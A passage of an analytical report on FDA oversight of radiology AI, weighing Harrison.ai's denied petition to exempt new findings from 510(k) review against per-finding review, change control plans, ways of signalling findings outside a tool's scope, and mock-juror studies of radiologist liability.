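The exemption would have removed the FDA's review before launch, but not the duty to test. All existing special controls would have stayed in force, as would the rules on quality systems, complaints, adverse events and recalls. But companies would have had more freedom in how they tested. Harrison.ai, quoted in Radiology Business, suggests "multi-finding studies that are more reflective of clinical practice". A company might, for instance, run all its algorithms on one group of ordinary patients instead of collecting separate images for each finding. Such a study could show how often a healthy patient receives at least one false flag, which the Annalise summaries do not show. The same study would be a poor test for rare conditions. If 0.38% of patients have a pneumothorax, as among the emergency patients mentioned earlier, a company would need about 36,600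 X-rays to find 139 cases, the number in Aidoc's test.

In return for the exemption, Harrison.ai offered new special controls. The American College of Radiology (2026), the radiologists' professional association, describes them in its comments to the FDA:

- **Monitoring.** The manufacturer would have to create and carry out a plan for the period after launch, including checks on performance. According to Carey, the manufacturer would also have decided how much monitoring the device's risk called for.
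- **Exportable results.** Users would have to be able to retrieve and export the software's results. A hospital could then compare unflagged scans with the diagnoses patients later received.
- **Instructions.** An electronic copy of the instructions would have to be available within the user interface, where a clinician could check what the tool covers.
- **Training.** The manufacturer could supply only sites with a training programme for that device. The programme would have to identify qualified users, meaning people able to interpret the images without the software.

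The training condition most directly addresses the problem of findings a tool doesn't report. A physician who can't read a chest X-ray can't tell what a pneumothorax tool has left out, and some triage tools already send their alerts to such physicians. The American College of Radiology strongly supported this condition, whatever the FDA decided about the rest, but asked the agency to define an adequate training programme and say who would check it.

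The college also noticed that exempting a tool from 510(k) filing would have left outsiders without a public 510(k) summary, their main source on what the tool covers and how well it performs. The new controls didn't address this, and instructions inside the software help only people who already have it. The college wanted the FDA to require a public information sheet for each exempt device.

### Findings removed during review

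Since the FDA refused the petition in April 2026, Harrison.ai has drawn attention to what it calls "invisible self-censorship," in which manufacturers remove findings or narrow their indications in response to the agency's feedback. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company says that the FDA tracks withdrawn applications and negative decisions but does not systematically track these changes, and it wants the agency to do so.

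Suppose a company applies to cover ten findings and the reviewers consider the test set too small for three of them. The company can spend months collecting more cases, or it can drop the three and sell the tool sooner. If it drops them, the public summary describes a seven-finding tool, and only the company and the FDA know that the original application covered ten.

Harrison.ai accepts that some removals may be appropriate. If the algorithm performed badly on those three findings, patients are better off without them. If it worked well but the disease was too rare for the company to prove it at a reasonable cost, patients lose something useful. A count of removals alone would not distinguish these cases, so the FDA would also have to record the reason for each removal.

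The claim is plausible but unmeasured. Harrison.ai doesn't estimate how often removals occur or give an example from its own products. The closest thing to evidence comes from comparing the US with other markets. Innolitics' *FDA Docket FDA-2025-P-5560* (2026) reports that AZmed, Radiobotics and Quibim also told the FDA that their US products were materially narrower than their European ones. The petition included a slide by the radiologist Keith Dreyer, who had shown an FDA advisory committee in November 2024 how many more AI findings were available in the UK, the EU and Asia than in the US. These comparisons don't show whether a company removed a finding after FDA feedback or never submitted it.

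The FDA has put every submission under one product code on hold, which is similarly ambiguous. Harrison.ai takes this as a sign that the agency's expectations about evidence need "a closer look", but it could just as well mean that companies keep submitting weak tests. The company's most practical suggestion is a formal way to challenge a study design before paying for the study, which could prevent some removals without lowering the standard of proof.

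### Supporters and their interests

Lunit told the FDA that repeating the 510(k) process for every minor update or new type of lesion brings "diminishing returns for safety" when the manufacturer is experienced, while raising costs and delaying access. Quibim wrote that the current pathway had forced companies to seek "narrow, single‑finding clearances" that don't match how radiologists work. It endorsed the petition, provided that the FDA also required transparency and training for qualified users.

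Accounts of support for the petition differ. Of the 20 submissions Innolitics classified, six were in favour, eight were in favour with conditions and six were against, whereas Carey reports that most of the more than 45 comments opposed it. Harrison.ai says commenters broadly agreed that the United States lags behind other markets and that patients are worse off as a result. Some opponents conceded part of this. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) rejected the exemption but recognised "legitimate challenges identified in this petition". The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include more than 200 health systems, replied that the current framework "is working".

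The companies making this case would profit from it. Harrison.ai has raised $240 million from investors and already has the broader product, so each submission it could skip would bring in revenue sooner. The American College of Radiology told its members that the exemption sought in the petition would cut costs and time to market, particularly for makers of multiple-finding devices. The exemption would also have favoured established companies over newcomers, who would still have needed a first clearance. Lunit presented this requirement as a safeguard against "unproven manufacturers", which are also its future competitors.

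Harrison.ai's staff deny that they want weaker rules. Harrison.ai co-founder Dimitry Tran says in Rad AI's *As Healthcare AI Changes On The Fly, FDA Reconsiders* that companies making clinical claims need evidence and "should expect audits". The company's commercial motive is a good reason to want independent evidence for its figures, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### What the case assumes

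The case depends on missed findings being less likely when a broader tool flags nothing. In the example above, the broader tool reduced the number of abnormal but unflagged X-rays from 137 to 40. If clinicians overlook 5% of such X-rays with the narrow tool, they miss about seven patients. With the broader tool, they would have to overlook about 17% to miss as many. That is a comfortable margin if clinicians search just as carefully with either tool, but they may search less carefully with the broader one, because a tool that checks for 124 findings gives them a much better reason to relax than a tool that checks for one. The 40 remaining X-rays may also be harder to read. Software that drafts whole reports could increase the risk further, since a report would look complete even if it left out a tumour the software had missed.

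Supporters also blame narrow tools mainly on regulation, but Tran told Rajan that the narrow approach "made sense for companies trying to get to a demo quickly". Harrison.ai had about 145 radiologists label nearly 800,000 chest X-ray studies, which few young companies could afford. Payment can also favour narrow tools. Medicare pays hospitals up to $241.39 extra per patient for Harrison.ai's hydrocephalus software, which looks for one condition. Some broad products do get through an ordinary 510(k), including Aidoc's 14-condition tool and DeepHealth's chest X-ray tool, which covers abnormalities from lung nodules to pneumothorax, according to *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026).

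The petition also relied on radiologists to notice when a tool goes wrong. Before exempting a device, the FDA considers, among other factors, whether users can readily detect changes that affect safety before those changes cause harm. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists can do so by looking at the images. This is reasonable for a false flag, because the radiologist opens the scan and sees no pneumothorax. But when the tool misses an abnormality, the radiologist notices the error only by finding the abnormality unaided, so the safeguard does not help a patient whose abnormality both miss.

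Lastly, the eligibility rule rested on the assumption that a company that has proved one tool can be trusted to judge its next one. Radiologists who responded to the American College of Radiology doubted this, especially when the new tool covers a different body area or type of scan. Harrison.ai's nine clearances are a respectable record, but the FDA checked the evidence for each before the product went on sale.

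## The case for reviewing each finding separately

The FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition in a letter to Rubrum Advising on April 1, 2026. The agency holds that a company must show it how well a tool works for each new finding, whatever the company has cleared before. One submission can cover several findings. Annalise put four groups of bleeding on brain CT into one 510(k), but it had to report accuracy for each group.

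Before the FDA refused the exemption, there was reason to think it might grant it. According to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *FDA in Flux* (2026), the Trump administration generally wants fewer regulatory barriers, and the FDA had recently revised its guidance in ways that seemed to relax the rules for some clinical software. Harrison.ai had argued that the exemption would fit the president's AI Action Plan.

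### Why skill with one finding may not carry over

Harrison.ai argued mainly that a company with a clearance has shown it knows how to develop this kind of software. The FDA replied, in a passage Carey quotes, that a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient in" the processes behind the cleared device, let alone those a future device would need. When the FDA clears a tool, it compares one product with one predicate. It doesn't certify the company's methods, and the company may use different ones next time.

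The agency gave examples of expertise that may not transfer between conditions. Developers have to understand the clinical workflow and the risks to patients, collect enough representative images, and choose a reference standard (the agreed diagnosis they score the software against).

The right reference standard depends on the finding. For vertebral fractures, Annalise had at least two radiologists judge each X-ray. For pneumothorax in patients lying on their backs, CT scans are more reliable, because radiologists reading X-rays may miss the same faint cases as the software. Breast cancer often has to be confirmed by biopsy, and a company that is good at organising panels of radiologists may have no experience of collecting biopsy results.

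The risks also differ between findings. A false flag for pneumothorax wastes a little of a radiologist's time, while a false mark on a mammogram can lead to a biopsy.

The FDA also objected to treating detection and diagnosis tools as interchangeable. Under the petition, a clearance for either type would have counted towards both, although the two need different tests. The developer of a detection tool has to test whether it finds the lesion. A diagnosis tool may score a suspicious area that the user has already picked out, in which case its developer has to test whether the score is right.

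RSNA similarly argued in its comments that a model's success on mammograms gives no assurance about lung nodules or the follow-up of brain cancer, and that even within one clinical field a model can do much worse at a new hospital. *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices from FDA* (2026), from the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit think tank in Washington, cites Windecker and colleagues (2025), who found that many AI devices cleared by the FDA lacked robust testing across different hospitals and populations. The center treats this as a reason to keep the FDA's review, though it is also a criticism of that review, since the FDA cleared those devices.

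Harrison.ai's results partly support both sides. The first version of its fracture tool caught 85.3% of vertebral fractures, while the least sensitive setting of its pneumothorax tool caught 89.1% of pneumothoraces. The gap is small, and the company clearly knows how to build chest X-ray software. But nobody could have predicted the 85.3% from the earlier clearance. The exemption would still have required Harrison.ai to run that test, so the dispute is over whether someone outside the company should check the test before the tool goes on sale.

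### Whether users or monitoring would catch a faulty tool

Harrison.ai proposed two substitutes for that check: the radiologists who use the tool and a monitoring plan run by the manufacturer. The FDA thought neither was good enough.

The FDA said that nobody may know a patient's true diagnosis until the software has already contributed to a wrong one. It was responding to the claim that radiologists would notice errors by looking at the images. Its example was a screening mammogram, on which a physician often can't tell a correct mark from a false one without a biopsy. So false flags, which are usually easy to spot when the finding is a collapsed lung, can go unrecognized on a mammogram.

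RSNA warned that failures in radiology AI "may be silent", because the device can seem to work normally while findings are missed or diagnoses come late. The National Center for Health Research called visual checks "obviously not relevant" to such software and argued that routine testing would come too late, since many patients could be harmed before anyone saw the pattern.

Whether users can detect a problem matters legally because it is part of one of four criteria the FDA applies before exempting a type of device. A device can also meet this criterion if changes to it would not materially increase the risk of injury, misdiagnosis or ineffective treatment. The other criteria are that the type has no significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks, that experts have established which characteristics make it safe and effective, and that changes are unlikely to move it into another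 risk class. Mintz reports that the FDA explained in detail why the petition did not meet the criteria. The agency also argued that it had no legal power to grant the exemption, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*.

The National Center for Health Research considers the criteria themselves too weak. It points out that people report harm from devices voluntarily and that good studies after launch are scarce, so a lack of reported harm may only mean that nobody looked for it. This objection is especially strong for out-of-scope findings. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour on an X-ray that a pneumothorax tool did not flag, the tool has worked as designed, and nobody has an obvious reason to report the missed tumour.

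A more practical problem was that manufacturers would have designed their own monitoring plans, and the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate them. One company might have compared every unflagged scan with the radiologist's final report while another waited for complaints, and the agency would have had no set point at which to tell the second that its plan was inadequate. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the limits of monitoring after launch among the FDA's main reasons for the denial, along with variable performance and the risk of false results.

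A narrower exemption might have avoided some of these problems, but Mintz notes that it might still have led to similar requests for many other products. Harrison.ai's reasoning had little to do with radiology, so any maker of a class II device could claim that one clearance proved its competence.

### The dispute over submissions put on hold

To support its doubts about experienced companies, the FDA pointed to the product code in which every submission it cleared had first been put on hold. According to Carey, many of these deficient submissions came from companies that already had an authorised detection, diagnosis or triage tool.

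In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai blames the holds on the standard of evidence rather than on the companies, because even companies that had succeeded before were held up.

The two accounts of the FDA's figure don't quite match. Carey describes all submissions cleared under the code and says that testing problems contributed to the hold in each case. Harrison.ai describes all submissions filed and says that testing problems contributed "in most cases". If Carey's version is right, the figure leaves out any submission that a company withdrew or the FDA rejected, and the holds it counts delayed products but didn't keep them off the market.

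Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what the companies did during it. If a company only had to add an analysis by age group, and the results were fine, that would support Harrison.ai's argument. If it had to replace an unrepresentative set of images and then found a lower sensitivity, the hold protected hospitals from a misleading figure. Neither Carey nor Harrison.ai breaks the holds down in this way. Because the hold rate was 100% for everyone, it also can't show whether experienced companies made fewer or smaller mistakes than newcomers. The rate is good evidence that a previous clearance does not guarantee a sound submission, but it doesn't help much in judging how far the FDA's review improves the tools.

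### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA's suggested alternative, the predetermined change control plan, lets a company make changes that the agency has reviewed in advance. Congress has written these optional plans into device law. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, agency staff explain that a plan has three parts. The company first describes each change it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for making and testing the changes, including the data it will use and the results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together.

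The company can skip a new submission only if it follows the protocol and the new version passes. The FDA warned in the December 2024 version of its guidance, which it has since replaced, that a deviation would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and selling such a device is illegal.

In an example from FDA staff, the hypothetical manufacturer of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers planned to retrain the software to run faster without letting sensitivity or specificity fall below a set level. The retrained version was 20% faster and just as accurate, so the company could release it without a submission. The company then wanted to change the dose of the drug used with the system. This change needed a new submission because it was not in the plan and could affect safety.

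A company with a pneumothorax tool could use a plan in a similar way. It might retrain the algorithm to catch more small pneumothoraces, or adapt it to images from another manufacturer's X-ray machine. Adding pneumonia would be much harder because it would change the indications, which name the conditions a tool looks for. The intended use might stay the same, since Annalise's fracture and pneumothorax tools shared one.

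FDA staff said that a plan might still include certain changes to the indications, such as compatibility with an additional device, but urged companies to discuss them with the agency first. Adding a disease is a much bigger change than adding a compatible scanner, and would most likely require another 510(k). Staff also recommended limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes, which would rule out a plan to add the more than 100 chest X-ray findings that Harrison.ai sells elsewhere but not in the United States. The current version of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2025), still presents the plans as a way to support "iterative improvement".

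Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but replied that the plans, "as currently administered, do not address the core problem". It objects to how much evidence the FDA demands, and a plan affects only when the company has to provide that evidence. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company backs three changes, all proposed by other commenters, that would apply to plans as well as ordinary submissions. The FDA would accept standalone studies in place of reader studies as the main evidence, make more use of data from other countries, and count time saved by clinicians as a clinical benefit.

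The case for accepting foreign data is good, since the broad version of the software already runs in many British and Asian hospitals. The FDA would still need to know whether those patients and scanners resemble American ones. Replacing reader studies would help Harrison.ai's current US products less than the company implies, because triage tools don't need such studies. It would mainly help the company bring to the US the version that marks findings on the image.

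Harrison.ai is right that a change control plan is a poor substitute for the exemption. The company wanted to add findings without a new review, and the plans mostly don't allow that. This limit makes sense from the FDA's point of view, because a new finding is the kind of change the agency wants to review.

RSNA would make the plans mandatory and stricter. Practices could report deviations directly to the FDA, ask for changes to a plan, and see a history of every version of the software. RSNA's reason is that many practices run tools from several companies at once. A radiologist may notice how two tools interact on the same worklist, which neither manufacturer can see.

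### What the American College of Radiology asked for

The American College of Radiology neither supported nor opposed the petition outright. Most of its recommendations applied only if the FDA granted an exemption, a condition the College repeats in a summary for its members. A smaller group of principles applied whether or not the FDA granted one.

| Subject | Supported whatever the FDA decided | Requested only for exempt tools |
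|---|---|---|
| Users | Clinicians who can read the images without the software, trained on the specific device | Sales only to sites that maintain the training programme |
| Information | More transparency about AI models | A public model card, with public summaries of the monitoring plan and its results |
| Monitoring | Continuous checks on performance in use | Participation in an independent national registry by manufacturers and sites |
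| The company's record | No specific request | An earlier clearance for a closely related tool |
| Inspection | No specific request | Random and targeted audits of the manufacturer's monitoring |

A model card is a short public description of an AI tool, including its performance and limits. A registry pools results from many hospitals so that each can compare its own with a national benchmark. The requests in the right-hand column did not take effect because the FDA refused the exemption. The college already runs a voluntary public list of AI tools and a voluntary registry, and it named both as suitable for the compulsory system. It might therefore have gained from its own proposal, but it also has more practical experience of such monitoring than most organisations.

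Before the petition, the American College of Radiology had already told the FDA that some existing statements of use don't distinguish physicians who interpret images from other staff who merely come into contact with the software. The distinction matters most for triage alerts that go to physicians outside radiology. The college also suggested that reader studies might matter less if only qualified users used the tools.

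The college took a position between Harrison.ai's and the FDA's on whether skill carries over. It thought that experience with a chest CT detector could reasonably count towards one for abdominal CT, but that experience with a chest X-ray detector should not count towards one for chest CT, because flat and three-dimensional images call for different data and methods. It also thought that a clearance for a narrow tool should not cover a broad foundation model, and worried that companies would obtain an easy first clearance just to qualify for the exemption. An exemption on these terms would have answered some of the FDA's objections about expertise, but the agency would still have had no way to review a monitoring plan before launch.

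Its members also worried about who would pay. Radiology providers in the United States receive no dedicated payment for testing an AI tool on their own patients or for monitoring it afterwards. Large hospitals may be able to absorb the cost, but small and community practices would mostly have to trust the manufacturer. The college raised this as an objection to the exemption, which would have moved more of the work to hospitals, but these practices already lack money for monitoring under the present system. A compulsory registry could have made things worse for them, because sites that couldn't afford to take part would not have been allowed to use the tool.

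### What a review of one finding leaves out

Almost all of these arguments concern whether a tool is right about the condition it looks for. They show that the FDA has good reason to check each finding, but not that a tool which passes is safe to use on a whole image.

If the test set for the 2025 Annalise clearance included an X-ray with a lung tumour and none of the five target conditions, the absence of any flag would count as five correct results, one for each condition. Reviewers could examine all five carefully without learning whether a radiologist who saw no flag went on to find the tumour.

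Reader studies leave the same gap. Under the rule for detection tools, as Ridley quotes it, the test is whether the device will improve reader performance "as intended", which for a fracture detector means finding fractures.

The FDA told Harrison.ai that it would not rely on radiologists to notice a tool's errors, because the correct diagnosis often becomes clear too late. Yet it relies on them completely for findings outside a tool's scope. Both positions can be right if radiologists read the rest of the image just as carefully when the tool flags nothing. If they read less carefully, the FDA's safeguard for out-of-scope findings is weakest on unflagged scans, where it has no other safeguard.

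The National Center for Health Research uses the history of mammography software to argue that regulators should ask for evidence of benefit to patients. It cites Lehman and colleagues (2015), who compared digital mammograms read with and without traditional detection software. The software did not improve sensitivity, specificity or the overall rate of cancer detection, and some radiologists had lower sensitivity when they used it. The center also cites an earlier study of the software's effect on screening, by Fenton and colleagues (2007), and summarises the experience as more recalls and false positives with no clear reduction in deaths. This history also supports reviewing each finding separately. The FDA had reviewed this kind of software for a single disease, while it was still in the highest risk class. If the FDA did not predict from that review how the software would affect radiologists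 looking for breast cancer, it is unlikely to predict from a similar review how software will affect their reading of findings that nobody measured.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to use, has already asked for the missing evidence. When it assessed software that helps urgent care staff find fractures, one hospital trust reminded it that some patients who come in for a bone X-ray turn out to have a tumour. In *Artificial intelligence technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care*, NICE replied that the software's ability to detect tumours was outside the assessment, but that it wanted research on whether staff detect or miss important conditions other than fractures, with and without the software. NICE allowed hospitals to use the tools while researchers collected this evidence, so patients will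 be exposed to any risk before the answer is known.

The FDA could ask for similar evidence before clearance without giving up separate review. Suppose readers normally find 80% of the important out-of-scope findings in a set of X-rays, and a study has to detect a fall to 75%. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, the study would need about 1,090 readings of such findings with the tool and the same number without it. The Chest-CAD study described earlier had 24 clinicians and 238 cases. If 46 of those cases had shown an out-of-scope finding, the clinicians would have produced 1,104 such readings in each condition. This calculation is rough because it treats readings of the same image as independent, but it suggests that a company already running a reader study could look for a fairly small effect by choosing some of its cases differently and scoring the whole image. This would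 cost the manufacturer of a triage tool much more, since it would have to set up a reader study that the rules don't currently require.

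## The case for reporting findings outside a tool's approved scope

Harrison.ai and the FDA disagree over how a company should prove that its tool works for a new condition. Another response is to leave approvals as they are and change what the clinician sees, so that a blank result gives less false reassurance. Suppose a pneumothorax tool analyses a chest X-ray that shows a lung tumour but no pneumothorax. At present, the tool doesn't flag the scan. Four other designs would give the clinician more information.

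| Design | What the clinician would see |
|---|---|
| Coverage list | "Checked for pneumothorax: not suspected. No other condition checked." |
| General warning | "Possible other abnormality", without a name |
| Unverified finding | "Possible lung mass (unverified)", perhaps with an outline on the image |
| Check after the report | Nothing during the reading. If the signed report doesn't mention the tumour, a later message that it may have missed a lung mass |

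### Listing what the tool checked

In its 2021 guidance for British hospitals, *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows*, the Royal College of Radiologists asks for every AI result to come with a declaration listing the abnormalities the software evaluated on that scan, with the sensitivity and specificity for each. For a head CT, these might be haemorrhage, skull fracture and infarct. A consultation draft of the second edition, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows*, keeps this requirement but changes the preferred format from a PDF stored with the images to coded data, with a PDF accepted only as a stopgap.

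The declaration would take one line for a pneumothorax tool, but it would contain 248 accuracy figures for Harrison.ai's European chest X-ray product, which covers 124 findings. Few clinicians would read that many figures during a shift.

The college doesn't ask for a list of the conditions the software didn't check, and nobody seems to have published a proposal for one. A complete list would be endless, but a fixed sentence such as "no other condition checked" would give the same information, though clinicians might not act on it. US triage tools are allowed to display very little from their image analysis, but the sentence would probably be acceptable even on them because it describes the product rather than the patient.

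Hospital systems also need a way to store a negative result, because a blank on a worklist could mean either that the software found nothing or that it never analysed the image. IHE (2022), an initiative that writes technical standards for hospital software, covers this in its specification for AI results. If an algorithm looks for a blood clot in the lung and finds none, the software records the clot under the heading "Clinical finding not suspected". IHE's reason is that radiologists can then tell the two cases apart.

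IHE treats an analysis that failed or never ran as a workflow matter and keeps it separate from the clinical results. Systems usually delete those workflow records soon after the task ends. If no algorithm looked for a tumour, tumours appear in neither record, so the clinician still has to notice that an entry is missing.

A coverage list also depends on the manufacturer's description of the product. *How AI should be used in radiology*, a review of commercial products, found that a significant number had incomplete or ambiguous statements of intended use. AuntMinnie's *Marketing, regulatory summaries may differ with AI tech* reports that researchers found the marketing of more than one in six radiology AI products in the United States to be inconsistent with the FDA clearance. A list based on sales material could overstate what the tool had checked.

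### Warning that something else looks abnormal

A general warning needs software that can detect an abnormality without training on labelled examples of it. In one technique, unsupervised anomaly detection, a model learns what images of healthy people look like and flags anything that deviates from them. In principle, it could flag a rare tumour that nobody had labelled in the training data.

The main weakness of anomaly-detection models is that they can't tell what kind of anomaly they have found or how serious it is, as Nakamura, Sonoda and colleagues (2024) explain in *It is Not Time to Kick Out Radiologists*. They expect many unnecessary consultations if clinicians relied on such a model. They were arguing against a proposal to replace radiologists with software that measures the lower spine on MRI scans. About 5% of those scans show something clinically significant outside the spine.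 The objection carries less weight where a radiologist reads every image anyway, because a false warning then leads to a second look instead of a consultation. It still carries some weight, because the radiologist has no idea where to look or when to stop.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to add a general warning to a single-finding tool. The closest evidence comes from software that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* reports that, at a cautious setting, the software classed as normal 60 (5%) of the 1,191 X-rays that had some abnormality. Most of those 60 showed only clinically irrelevant findings, but 11 had relevant findings and 4 had urgent ones, including a mass near the root of the lung. At the default setting, the software classed 311 (26%) as normal, 28 of them with urgent findings.

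The cautious setting would clearly be safer for patients with a tumour, but it would also put warnings on more healthy X-rays. At either setting, the absence of a warning would now apply to the whole image rather than to one finding, which would give a clinician more reason to relax than the absence of a warning from a pneumothorax tool. The 28 urgent cases would be among the images that looked safest.

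Even a correct warning can do harm. Kwee, Yakar and colleagues (2023), in *Can we revolutionize diagnostic imaging by keeping Pandora’s box closed?*, argue that incidental findings generally lead to low-value care and that doctors can seldom ignore a finding they have seen. They propose algorithms that keep incidental findings out of the displayed image. This makes some sense for a harmless cyst, but the algorithm would have to tell the cyst from an early cancer, and if it mistook a cancer for a cyst, nobody would see the evidence.

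*Pros and cons of reporting incidental findings in lung cancer screening* takes the more moderate position that only clinically significant findings that doctors can act on should be reported. A general warning can't be limited to such findings because it doesn't distinguish one abnormality from another.

### Showing findings marked as unverified

Some manufacturers have models that can recognise far more findings than a given country allows them to report. Harrison.ai sells software that reports 124 chest X-ray findings in Europe and five in the United States. A company can build a smaller model for the stricter market, or it can install the full model and hide most of the output. In the second case, a score for a lung mass may already exist when the American radiologist opens the scan, and showing it would take almost no extra work.

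No one seems to have published a proposal for reporting findings outside a tool's approved scope. Harrison.ai comes closest in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, where it asks the FDA to track removed findings but doesn't ask for permission to display them.

This design greatly benefits the patient if the hidden score is right and the radiologist has overlooked the tumour. But the clinician can't know how much to trust the score. RSNA told the FDA that each new intended use brings its own kinds of failure, which only dedicated testing can reveal. A single "unverified" mark would cover a finding with 95% sensitivity and another with 60%. It would also cover both a finding that the company sells in Europe with a certificate and one that nobody has tested. A mark that distinguished between these cases would be more useful.

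Someone would also have to review each unverified finding. An article in the ACR Bulletin, the magazine of the American College of Radiology, describes how radiologists and AI experts at Emory University discussed whether to treat AI's incidental findings like the marks made by older breast imaging software. Radiologists dismiss many of those marks without mentioning them in the report. Most participants thought that when AI is used on an individual patient's case, a physician should always review any incidental finding and communicate it as needed. On that view, a radiologist couldn't ignore a finding just because it was unverified.

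### Comparing the signed report with the image

Of the four designs, only the check after the report has had a large test. The Lithuanian company Oxipit sells it as ChestEye Quality, which has a class IIb CE mark. One algorithm analyses the chest X-ray, another extracts the findings from the radiologist's written report, and the software lists any finding from the image analysis that is missing from the report.

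Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, ran the AI software on 25,104 past X-rays from a general hospital in Tilburg and a cancer centre in Amsterdam. The software found a discrepancy in 5,289 of them (21.1%). A radiologist employed by Oxipit judged 47 of these to be clinically relevant misses, and radiologists at the two hospitals then confirmed 35 of the 47. They rejected the other 12 because the finding wasn't clearly there (seven), was already known and unchanged (three) or didn't matter clinically (two).

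The 35 confirmed misses were 25 lung nodules or masses, six pneumothoraces and four consolidations (areas of lung where a substance such as fluid or pus has replaced the air). All six pneumothoraces were small. One nodule was in a 63-year-old woman with ovarian cancer whose X-ray the radiologist had reported as normal. CT confirmed the nodule, which was a metastasis.

That is one confirmed miss for every 717 X-rays, and about 151 discrepancies for every confirmed miss. Many discrepancies were the algorithm's errors, while others arose because the report was vague. In a random sample of 529 reports, 94 contained phrases such as "known extensive disease", which the software could not match to a specific finding. If the software had shown its discrepancies to radiologists as they read, it would have marked about one X-ray in five, and nearly all of those marks would have been useless.

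Checking the discrepancies afterwards keeps the workload manageable. Oxipit's radiologist reviewed all 5,289 cases in less than five hours, or about three seconds each, which comes to under nine minutes per confirmed miss. For a hospital that reads tens of thousands of chest X-rays a year, that seems a modest amount of work to find an early cancer. But three seconds is very little time to judge a case, and the reviewer had no access to earlier images. The hospitals' radiologists saw only the 47 cases the reviewer had kept, so some of the 5,242 dismissed discrepancies may have been real misses. Oxipit also sells the service, although that gave its reviewer more reason to keep doubtful cases than to discard them.

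Topff and colleagues cite two studies with higher rates than the 0.1% from the Dutch hospitals. AI detected relevant missed abnormalities in 2.4% of X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal in one study, and in 11.3% in the other. These rates aren't directly comparable with the Dutch figure because both studies looked only at X-rays with normal reports, and researchers differ in what they count as a miss.

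This design still covers only what its software can detect. Seven findings could trigger a review: nodules or masses, consolidation, pneumothorax, air around the heart, free air in the abdomen, rib fractures and misplaced devices such as tubes. A pleural effusion that the radiologist left out would not have triggered one. If the software had detected only pneumothorax, it could have found at most the six pneumothoraces and none of the nodules.

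Rare conditions are hard to test as well. *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm* started from more than 13 million radiology reports and ended with 279 X-rays on which doctors had later corrected a missed or mislabelled finding. That was too few to measure how well the algorithm caught missed cavities or lung fibrosis.

The check also comes late. A delay of a few days matters little for most lung nodules, but a patient with a pneumothorax may have gone home by then. The check also does not help an emergency physician who sees no alert and acts before the radiologist has written a report.

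### Unapproved output under US and EU law

Neither the FDA nor the EU seems to have published guidance on displaying findings marked "unverified", so whether this is allowed depends on their general rules, which offer little support for it.

In the United States, a product's design can count as evidence of its intended use, along with its labels and advertising. If a tool outlines a lung mass, the FDA could reasonably conclude that the company intends it to find lung masses, regardless of the mark beside the outline. The company would then need a new 510(k), as Annalise did for fractures. A triage tool that displayed the outline would also fall under the stricter rule for detection tools.

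Article 7 of the MDR bars manufacturers from suggesting uses for a device beyond the intended purpose assessed for conformity. A European company could add the lung mass to the intended purpose and prove that the tool detects it, but the finding would then be verified. If the company left the lung mass out, displaying it on the screen would suggest a use that the certificate doesn't cover.

A general warning would probably be subject to the same rules, because "possible other abnormality" is also a claim about the patient. The company would have to prove that claim across many different kinds of disease. A coverage list should be lawful in both systems, since it only repeats the approved scope.

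Clinicians have more freedom than manufacturers. US law generally lets physicians use a legally marketed device as they judge best for a patient, although the American College of Radiology has warned that some uses go beyond what the FDA would regard as the practice of medicine. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists wants hospitals to use algorithms strictly within their approved purpose, and warns in a draft that "scope creep" could harm patients. A hospital that followed this advice would have to switch off an unverified display.

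Both systems have separate rules for clinical studies of unapproved devices. In such a study, a hospital could lawfully show the extra findings to some radiologists and measure what they did with them. The study would also give the company the evidence it needs for approval.

### How mock jurors judged radiologists

Radiologists have their own reason to be wary of extra output. If the software shows a tumour and the radiologist dismisses it, a patient's lawyer can use the record of the disagreement.

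Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this on members of the public. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the experiment, which was published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. One group of 652 people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one sued for missing a cancer. The researchers randomly assigned the people in each group to one of five versions of the case. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

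| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

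In the brain bleed case, when the radiologist rejected a correct AI flag, the share of participants siding with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was used. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share was not significantly different from the share with no AI. Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist in both the brain bleed and cancer cases, though much less in the cancer case. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that this is because people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they learn that it makes mistakes.

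The team's next experiment, with 282 participants, varied how the radiologist worked. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a case in which AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist saw none, and the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI result already visible, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did.

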